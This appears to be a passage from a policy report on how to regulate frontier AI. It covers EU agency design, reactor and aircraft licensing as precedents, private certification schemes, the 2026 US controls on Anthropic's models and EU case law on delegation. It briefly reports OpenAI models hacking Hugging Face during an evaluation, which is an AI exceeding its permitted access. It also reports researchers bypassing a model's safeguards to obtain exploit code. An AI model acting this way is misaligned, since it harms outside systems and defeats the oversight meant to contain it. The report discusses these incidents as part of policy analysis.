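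Britain offers a partial test of whether a regulator's independence deters foreign threats. In January 2026 its independent media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X over sexualised AI images. The US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation, even though the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines. Bruegel expects such threats to be empty in the long run, but Ofcom's independence did not prevent this one.

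Legislators could also still give in to US pressure. Instead of demanding that the EU drop a case, the US could demand that it weaken the law or cut the agency's powers. The Digital Omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, and only a few words had to change to let the AI Office choose whether to open an investigation. Nothing suggests that the US asked for that change.

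Still, changing a law is harder than quietly postponing a fine, because it needs majorities in the Parliament and the Council and happens in public. The EU would also lose more by it. Suppose a law will lead to ten cases, each worth 3 to the EU. Abandoning the law would lose the EU 30, so it would not be worth doing to avoid a single trade war that would lose it 5. The US would have to threaten a much larger trade war, or a new one after every case. An agency would therefore make interference harder, but not impossible.

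Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, the Commission would still designate companies and models, and it would be easier to pressure than the agency. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes the computing threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission decides. A foreign government could press the Commission to accept that argument. If the Commission did, the agency could no longer enforce the systemic-risk duties for that model, however independent its board was. The EU could reduce this risk by setting strict criteria for exemptions and requiring the Commission to publish its reasons.

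In the model, the EU is also a single player that cares about trade, whereas a board consists of people who can be threatened individually. In August 2025 Trump threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. In December the US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, citing concerns about free speech and the targeting of American platforms. A visa ban does the US almost no harm, so threatening one is more credible than threatening a trade war. Removal protection would not help against such threats. A board of six may even be easier to intimidate than the Commission, whose 27 members share responsibility for its decisions.

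## The case for a safety regulator that licenses AI models before release

If an independent agency took over the AI Office's present powers, developers could still release a model without its permission. Supporters of pre-release licensing want to require developers to convince a regulator that a model is safe before anyone can use it, as the makers of reactors, airliners and medicines already must.

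*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that designs a system for licensing AI models before release, calls this approach "approval regulation". The regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate safety, and a firm may sometimes need its approval even to develop a product.

American drug law shows how much it matters whether a product can go on sale when the regulator does nothing. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling. Since 1962 companies have needed the FDA's approval, so a drug stays off the market while the FDA is undecided.

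### How a reactor gets a license

The NRC has two main routes for licensing a reactor. On the older one, a company applies first for a construction permit and later, with the final design, for an operating license. The newer route, which the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia took, combines the two.

Southern Nuclear, which runs the reactors, applied for the licenses in March 2008. It had to describe the site, the design, the plant's behaviour in an accident, the emergency plans and its own finances. NRC engineers checked the analysis, asked for more information where it fell short, and wrote a safety evaluation and an environmental study. A standing committee of outside experts also reviewed the safety case. Members of the public could request a hearing on specific objections, and the law required a hearing even if nobody objected. In February 2012 the commissioners voted four to one to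 issue the licenses. The chairman voted against because he wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident.

Southern Nuclear still could not start the reactors. The license for each unit listed several hundred inspections and tests to show that the company had built what it had described. The company could not load fuel into Unit 3 until the NRC confirmed, in August 2022, that the unit had met them all. Licensing had taken almost four years, and construction took much longer.

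The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can reject an application for lack of evidence, without having to show that the reactor is dangerous. In January 2022 it rejected an application for a small reactor from Oklo, a start-up, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment.

A nuclear plant's first license lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC oversees the plant for as long as it runs. NRC inspectors work permanently at each site, and the operator must report incidents and get permission for significant design changes. The NRC can also order a shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty.

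In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Future applicants may therefore get a decision sooner, but they will still need a license.

### How an aircraft gets a type certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The manufacturer applies for one, and the two sides agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. These are usually the safety standards in force on the date of the application. If the aircraft has a feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

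The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It carries out the tests, and under delegated certification its own employees make many of the findings on the FAA's behalf. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft, but only once the agency agrees that it is ready. In 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the 777X was not ready, and these flights began only in July 2024.

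The FAA certifies an aircraft design if the manufacturer has shown compliance and the agency has found no feature that makes the aircraft unsafe. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals. Afterwards, the manufacturer must report serious defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet.

Special conditions are the closest precedent for AI, because they let a regulator approve a new technology without waiting for a complete set of rules. Existing standards did not adequately cover the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, so the FAA wrote special conditions for them in 2007 and certified the aircraft in 2011. In January 2013, after batteries failed on two 787s, the FAA grounded the American fleet until Boeing had redesigned the installation. The FAA and Boeing had both misjudged how the batteries would fail, and approval was useful partly because the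 FAA could still intervene afterwards.

### What the AI Act requires instead

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents (summarised in Mehta, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, 2026). A reactor operator has similar duties, but must satisfy the regulator before operating the reactor.

| | Reactor | Airliner | AI model with systemic risk |
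|---|---|---|---|
| **Step before use** | NRC issues a license | FAA certifies the design | Provider notifies the Commission and assesses the risks |
| **If the regulator makes no decision** | The reactor stays off | The aircraft carries no passengers | The provider may release the model |
| **If the evidence is inconclusive** | The company must supply more | The manufacturer must test further | The Office must investigate |

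Suppose a developer cannot tell from its tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Under the AI Act, the developer could judge the risk acceptable and release the model, and the Office would need grounds to restrict it. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to run better tests first. *Certified Safe* counts this as a main advantage of approval, since developers know far more about their models than the government does. Needing permission gives them a reason to share that knowledge.

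### The argument for licensing AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) is the best-known early statement of the argument. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open release. A license could prevent the harm instead of punishing a company after it has broken the rules, as fines do.

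They distinguished a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one. A development license might be necessary because thieves can steal a model before release, and because companies use models internally while testing them. American law already has such rules for some dangerous research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories must register and accept inspections before they handle certain pathogens.

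The 2026 incidents strengthen this part of the argument. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a license required only for release might not have prevented the hack.

Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. The dangers they listed included an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. At least for cyberattacks, the evidence of possible harm is much stronger than it was. It is less clear that other rules are inadequate, because the EU has been able to enforce its own only since August.

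Their other preconditions are further from being met. They wanted agreed safety standards, reliable ways to test models against them, and a regulator with enough expertise to resist capture. They also warned that regulation could strengthen the largest companies, and said governments should work against this. *Certified Safe* notes that the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have publicly backed approval before release, and such companies can afford an expensive application more easily than a new competitor can.

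### A type certificate for AI

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process to models above a high computing threshold. Before training, the developer would apply for permission, describing the model, its expected abilities and the developer's security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out the conditions of its release and the safety measures that must continue.

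In support, the report cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though nothing suggests that aircraft certification was the main cause. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also keep passengers safe, so the earlier record is not due to certification alone.

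The report itself names five obstacles. A developer might use an unapproved model internally. Regulators would have to write requirements that are both specific and complete, and someone would have to invent reliable experiments for them. A computing threshold might cover many safe models. The process might also slow American innovation.

Later proposals mostly stop short of a full license. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before deploying advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused. The bill did not define a passing result. Another 2025 bill would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

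Mehta proposes graded requirements, beginning with a voluntary pilot for models that companies use internally. The main score multiplies a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, its autonomy and its reach (how many users and systems it could affect). A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score a tenth as high as one with the same training computation and a 1 on both factors. Models with higher scores would face more testing, independent audits and slower deployment. This avoids a single decision to approve or refuse a model, but the regulator would still have to estimate both factors, and a model's reach can change quickly.

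American developers might also challenge a license as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. American courts generally expect a system that requires permission to speak to have clear criteria, make quick decisions and place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. Licensing is attractive because it places the burden of proof on developers, and this last requirement would reverse that.

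### Why approval may suit AI poorly

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a leading history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a license that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug tablet has a fixed composition, but developers keep changing a model's instructions, tools and safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the company changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks of release. A regulator would have to decide whether these were one product, two or three.

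It is also hard to know which harms to test for. A drug trial can measure deaths and known side effects, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Risks can also spread between companies' systems. Mehta's example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that works on one company's system and then on similar ones. One company may also train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, so it is unclear which of them should apply for the license.

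The FAA approves major modifications to aircraft separately, and a company that modifies another firm's aircraft must get its own approval. An AI regulator could similarly ignore small updates and require a new application when a change adds dangerous abilities or weakens a safeguard. Unknown harms would be much harder to deal with. If the tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, licensing delays both and gives the public false confidence in the models that pass.

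Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve testing. The AI Act could serve this purpose, because its evaluations and incident reports would show which tests predict real problems.

### The United States in 2026

The United States began to control the release of AI models in 2026 without passing a licensing law. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release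 it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but noted that the same section of the order created much of the structure a mandatory system would need.

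Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a few partners. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. The company has an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not weigh its account against the government's because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic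 “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out.

The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to.

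Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the order of 12 June as part of an "ad hoc" regime. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power.

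Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch less than two weeks later, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank that leans towards the Democrats. Conner also argued in the legal publication Lawfare in October that the administration had created a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, had already called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

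GPT-5.6 is better evidence for that description than the order against Anthropic, which came after release and resembled a recall, a measure the AI Office can also request. OpenAI held back a finished product until the government was satisfied. It had formally agreed to do so, but it had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight.

### A license without a statute

An applicant for a reactor license can read the rules, see the NRC's written reasoning and challenge the decision in court. AI developers had much less information. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the White House refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information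 on AI Testing Framework*. Large companies had seen the framework, but open-source developers were mostly left out. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes this as a competitive advantage for the large companies.

A statute could fix most of these problems even without an independent regulator. The FAA belongs to a government department, yet manufacturers know which rules they must meet. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) makes a related criticism, that the June order relies on executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The President would still make the decision, but under tighter conditions.

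Independence would also help reduce suspicion about motives. The administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department moved to label it a supply chain risk. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the June order, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. But a cabinet member made the decision in private, so Anthropic's customers had no good way to rule out that influence. The testers' position has since become less clear too. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

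For Europe, the episode weakens the assumption that without licensing, developers can release models freely. When a model seemed dangerous enough, a government hostile to AI regulation restricted it within days, using a law written for other purposes. European users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and no European authority had a say.

A European license might also depend on American cooperation, because the regulator would need to test American companies' models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the administration's secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the EU would have to refuse those models or approve them without testing them itself.

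## The case against a single powerful AI regulator

A regulator that licenses AI models can keep them off the market, and some critics doubt that any government body would use that power well. They fear that AI companies would capture the regulator, or that it would block useful technology. Many of them still want someone to check frontier AI, but they would give the job to competing private bodies under government supervision.

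Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a regulator to defer to companies that know more than it does. He also points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and journalists, and a central regulator would give all their lobbies a single body to pressure. A lawyers' association could ask it to require that a human lawyer check every contract an AI drafts. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts publicly.

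He also doubts that legislators would pay for a good regulator. Both American parties support export controls on AI chips, yet Congress has underfunded the office that enforces them.

The lobbying argument is weaker against a regulator with a narrow mandate. If the law confined the regulator to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, lobbyists would have little to ask for. A country without an AI regulator can also have a single point of control over AI. In June 2026, one letter from the US Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to switch off two models.

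In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) objects to most technology-specific rules. He argues that officials cannot foresee how a technology will develop and that their rules soon become outdated, so he would rely on general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. But general law mostly acts after the harm has occurred, which is a serious weakness if the harm is an epidemic.

### The NRC's record on new reactors

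The critics' main historical example is the NRC. According to President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register 2025), the United States approved 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC has approved since then, only two have entered commercial operation. The order blames a regulator that guards against remote risks and disregards the harm its caution does. *Licensing and Permitting Reforms to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Deployment* (Jacobs, Jantarasami and Fishman 2024) notes that Vogtle 3, which came online in July 2023, was the first new commercial design to go from an NRC license to operation in the agency's nearly 50 years.

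Safety regulators plausibly have an incentive to be too cautious. The public will blame an official who approves a reactor that later melts down. If she delays a safe reactor for five years, smoke from the coal plant that runs in its place may kill people, but nobody will trace their deaths to her.

The reviews were long. Vogtle's took almost four years, and North Anna 3's, in Virginia, lasted from November 2007 to June 2017, according to NRC records. Preparing an application can cost far more than the review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million developing the information for its application, World Nuclear News reported in *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway. The application ran to 12,000 pages, and the company supplied 2 million more pages for audits, according to the Department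 of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*.

The NRC's fees are small compared with the cost of a large reactor. The NRC says its staff spent an average of 89,261 hours on each site's application for a combined license to build and operate. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that comes to about $28 million, and contractors added about $5 million. Vogtle's two new reactors cost more than $30 billion. As the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) points out, the fees matter more to a start-up, which must pay them before it earns anything.

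### Other reasons for the lack of reactors

The order's comparison with the years before 1978 is misleading. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after 1978, so the NRC had hardly any new projects to approve. During that time, the NRC also gave operating licenses to many of the 133 reactors that the order counts in the earlier period.

The Congressional Research Service's 2006 report *Nuclear Power* attributes utilities' renewed interest in nuclear power mainly to higher natural gas prices, better operation of existing reactors and uncertainty about future limits on coal emissions. An NRC list, *Expected New Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2011), shows 16 applications in 2007 and 2008, one in 2009 and none in 2010. The applications therefore stopped before the NRC had decided on any of them, and before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Gas prices had fallen sharply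 by then, and American electricity consumption barely grew between 2007 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy* lists cheap gas and worries about Fukushima among the reasons companies lost interest.

The NRC issued 14 combined licenses between 2012 and 2018. Three licensees later asked it to cancel theirs, according to the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, and NRC statistics list six cancelled licenses. Companies have completed only the two reactors at Vogtle. In South Carolina, the owners abandoned two partly built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The NRC finally certified NuScale's design in January 2023, but NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project that November because too few utilities had signed up for the power. An energy analyst had already told Fortune (2023) that the design could not compete on price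 with renewables and batteries.

Some of the delay had causes other than excessive caution. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) attributes the long reviews of large reactors partly to their complexity and partly to the applicants' business needs. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Nuclear Power* (2023) that the NRC had trouble hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license new kinds of reactor.

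Critics can still reasonably reply that a regulator's rules can make reactors expensive, and that these costs do not appear in its fees. If it demands a design change halfway through construction, for example, workers must redo what they have built while the owner pays interest on its loans. Utilities may have stopped ordering reactors partly because they expected such costs. The NRC can also work faster than it used to. It says it reviewed TerraPower's construction permit application for a reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, instead of the planned 27.

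The record therefore shows that the nuclear regulator was slow and demanding, but did not block reactor construction by refusing licenses. Delay would do more damage in AI. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a four-year review is short compared with its working life. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, so a review of three and a half years, like NuScale's, would amount to a ban.

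### Private certification in return for legal protection

Ball proposes a voluntary alternative. A government commission would license private certifiers, and a developer could choose one. The certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, the developer could not be sued for damages when other people misused its model.

If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster, but could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer's protection would not cover harm from its own use of its models. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the July 2026 hack, for example, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

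Ball does not settle who would pay the certifiers. He expects them to compete partly on cost, which suggests that developers would pay fees, and he thinks philanthropists would contribute. To keep certifiers independent, he suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many employees come from the industry.

The main safeguard is a collective penalty. If a certifier ignores violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified loses legal protection. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even a cheap one. But if one certifier covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The certifier would know that the commission might hesitate to do this, and so would have less reason to act on violations.

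The plan would need changes for Europe. It protects developers only from private claims for damages, so a certified company would still have to obey the AI Act and could be fined under it.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making private regulation compulsory, an idea they first put forward in 2019. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

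One proposal would have the government decide what regulation must achieve and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators and pay its fees. The regulator could set technical requirements, monitor the company and, if the government authorises it, impose fines. Regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but all would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences.

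Hadfield and Clark give the example of a rule against models that help people make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A public expert group would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons. The group would let the companies choose the tests, and would make its demands more precise as it learned from the results.

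Private regulators would give investors a reason to pay for better tests. A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, so a developer might satisfy Europe and the United States with one set of tests. That would help if the US government prevented American companies from sharing unreleased models with European officials, though it could restrict a private tester too.

Frontier AI may have too few companies to support several competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would not be enough. They also expect competing regulators to make the government's task easier, because it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But Zenner and Koomen count only 10 to 14 companies in their plan for supervising general-purpose models and data, so supervising regulators instead of companies would save a European supervisor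 little work.

### How to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could reward private regulators for doing their job well. In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its decision and then choose whether to develop safely or cut corners, which is faster.

In the main example, good testing costs the regulator 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Lax testing costs nothing and catches none. The government can offer a reward of 1.2 in one of two ways. A bounty rewards the regulator only for catching an unsafe company. "Vigilant incentives" reward it unless the government finds that it missed one.

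The table shows what a good regulator earns. A lax regulator earns 0 in all four cases, because companies cut corners when they see that it is lax.

| Companies' response to good testing | Bounty | Vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|
| They develop safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| They cut corners anyway | −0.28 | −0.57 |

The bounty fails because a regulator that deters companies from cutting corners has nobody left to catch. It loses 1 and would do better to be lax, but then the companies cut corners again. With vigilant incentives, the regulator earns 0.2 for the same work. However, if good testing does not change what companies do, the regulator loses money under both schemes and stops investing.

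Bova and colleagues consider this last result useful. In their model, testing mostly fails to deter companies when the risk is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time. In those cases, society may prefer speed. They find that a government regulator with equally good tests would prevent more unsafe development but would also slow down harmless projects.

This evidence against a public regulator for frontier AI is weaker than it first appears. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than there are at the frontier. In the model, needless regulation also matters much less once an accident would do enough harm to outsiders, as an accident with a frontier model might. Vigilant incentives work only if the government can discover what a private regulator missed, so the government must be able to monitor AI companies itself.

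### The credit rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid private credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. A bank that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency. The agencies gave their top rating to many securities that later collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark blame this failure on the lack of formal government oversight and the agencies' legal protection from liability for mistakes. The private regulators they propose could lose their licenses, but companies would still choose and pay their own regulators, so a regulator could win customers by being lenient until the government noticed.

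The government might notice a tester's mistake too late. Bad mortgage ratings came to light when borrowers stopped paying. A dangerous ability that a tester has missed in an AI model may stay hidden until someone uses it. To find it earlier, the government would need experts who could repeat the tests and judge whether they were good enough. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would have to hire such people and fund them properly.

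After the financial crisis, the EU put credit rating agencies under ESMA's supervision, though issuers still pay for most ratings. A European market in AI regulation would need a similar public supervisor, so the EU would still have to decide whether to make that supervisor independent of the Commission.

The EU can also use private expertise without letting companies choose who checks them. The AI Office can already commission outside experts to evaluate a model, and an independent agency could do the same. Testers who wanted more of this work would have to satisfy the regulator rather than the developer.

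## Which powers EU law allows an agency to hold

The EU can give an agency only the powers that its treaties permit. The treaties do not say how far legislators may go, so the limit comes from the rulings of the EU's highest court. The leading judgment, in a case about scrap metal, dates from 1958.

### The Meroni case

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, wanted to control the price of scrap. It required steelmakers that used scrap to pay into a fund that evened out the price difference between imported scrap and scrap from the member countries. The High Authority, the predecessor of today's Commission, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run the fund and set the contribution rate.

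In October 1956 the High Authority ordered two Italian sister companies called Meroni to pay an overdue sum calculated by bodies in Brussels. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, reconstructs the dispute from the court's files. The companies complained mainly that nobody had properly explained the calculation. The High Authority replied that it had not given full reasons because it had delegated the task, and so delegation became the central issue almost by accident.

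The Court annulled both orders. If the High Authority had run the fund itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish data, and it could not escape these duties by delegating the work. The Advocate General, the Court's legal adviser, had reached the same result on that ground alone. The judges went further and limited which powers an institution may delegate. It may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that it would "make possible the execution of actual economic policy", because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's.

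If the Meroni doctrine applied to a town council, the council could let a contractor fine drivers who park for more than two hours, since a judge can check the times. But the council itself would have to decide how much of the town centre to use for parking, because that means weighing the shopkeepers' interests against the residents'.

The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval of the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough. A Commission veto alone would therefore not make a broad delegation lawful today.

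### Pension offices and short selling

*Romano* (1981) concerned a committee that coordinated social security for people who had worked in more than one member state. The committee had decided which exchange rate pension offices should use. The Court held that a body like this, with no basis in the treaty, could not adopt "acts having the force of law". *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) reads the judgment as confining agencies to non-binding decisions. On that reading, no agency could fine an AI company.

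The Court took a more permissive view of agency powers in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had allowed ESMA, its securities regulator, to restrict or ban short selling, in which investors sell shares they do not own in the hope that the price will fall. The British government asked the Court to annul this power. It relied on both earlier judgments, according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014), and also disputed the law's legal basis.

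The Court upheld the power because the law set conditions on its use. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency* (2014) lists them. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider the side effects, consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk, and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could define in more detail what counted as a threat. The judges found the powers "precisely delineated" and open to review by a court. *Romano* did not rule out the power, because the treaties now expressly allow agencies to adopt binding acts.

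The same judgment matters for the legal basis of an AI agency. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works, and requires only a qualified majority of governments. The Court's adviser thought that ESMA's emergency powers went beyond harmonisation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation*, 2013). The judges disagreed, and added that measures under Article 114 may bind individual companies as well as member states. The AI Act rests mainly on this article, and Zenner and Koomen consider it the most plausible basis for their enforcement agency.

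### Two rulings on failing banks

The Court has since dealt twice with the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles the failure of large banks. In June 2017 the SRB transferred Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. Investors went to court, and in *Commission v SRB* (2024) the Court had to decide whether they could challenge the SRB's plan or only the Commission's approval.

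The Court of Justice of the European Union held that only the Commission's approval of the plan had legal force. Such a plan has to balance financial stability, the member states' public finances and the interests of shareholders and creditors, and an EU institution must make the final assessment of that balance. A veto had not been enough in *Meroni*, but here the Commission could also replace the SRB's assessment with its own, and the SRB then had eight hours to change the plan. The Court called the technical and discretionary parts of the plan "inextricably linked" and refused to separate them. It also said the *Meroni* doctrine applies to decisions about a single company as much as to general rules.

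It is unclear how much control the Commission exercises in under an hour. Simoncini reports the objection that when the Commission largely refers to an agency's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it made the decision itself or merely validated the agency's.

In December 2025 the Court took a broader view of the SRB's powers. It rejected an argument by ABLV, a Latvian bank, that the SRB could not decide by itself against using the EU's resolution procedure. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) gives two main reasons. The SRB only had to judge whether the bank's situation met the legal conditions, without choosing what to do about it, and its decision neither imposed measures nor committed money. The SRB welcomed the confirmation that it could make such decisions "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

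An agency can evidently make a binding decision alone when the law specifies what it must assess, even if the assessment takes expert judgment. It needs the backing of an EU institution when the decision means choosing between public goals. Some decisions about frontier AI would involve both expert assessment and a choice between public goals.

### What existing agencies decide

| Agency | What it decides itself | What the Commission decides |
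|---|---|---|
| **EASA** (aviation) | Certificates for aircraft designs | Binding safety rules, fines |
| **EMA** (medicines) | Its scientific opinion on a medicine | Authorisation of the medicine, fines |
| **ESMA** (securities) | Registration and fines for credit rating agencies | Adoption of detailed rules |
| **AMLA** (money laundering) | Which firms to supervise directly, orders, fines | Adoption of detailed rules |

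EASA can issue certificates in its own name because it applies detailed safety rules that the Commission has adopted. It also publishes technical specifications that have no force of law, but the industry regards them as binding, according to the legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Simoncini cites. The EMA's task is harder to reduce to rules because deciding whether a cancer drug's benefits justify its side effects is partly a value judgment. The Commission takes legal responsibility for that judgment.

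Legislators limited ESMA's discretion over fines by specifying how to calculate them. The law on credit rating agencies lists the possible infringements, gives a range of fines for each, and sets fixed multipliers for adjusting the basic amount, such as 1.5 for a breach that lasted more than six months. In 2019 ESMA used these rules to fine Fitch just over €5 million over conflicts of interest. An independent officer investigates each case and ESMA's board decides it. Companies can appeal, and Bruegel notes that the EU's courts may raise a fine as well as lower it.

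AMLA will have the widest powers of the four. It will choose about 40 firms to supervise directly from those that operate in at least six member states and carry a high risk. AMLA's creation shows only that the legislators thought EU law permits large delegations, although Bruegel takes it as confirmation that the law does. AMLA has not yet begun direct supervision, so the Court has had no decisions of that kind to review.

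### Designating, questioning and testing

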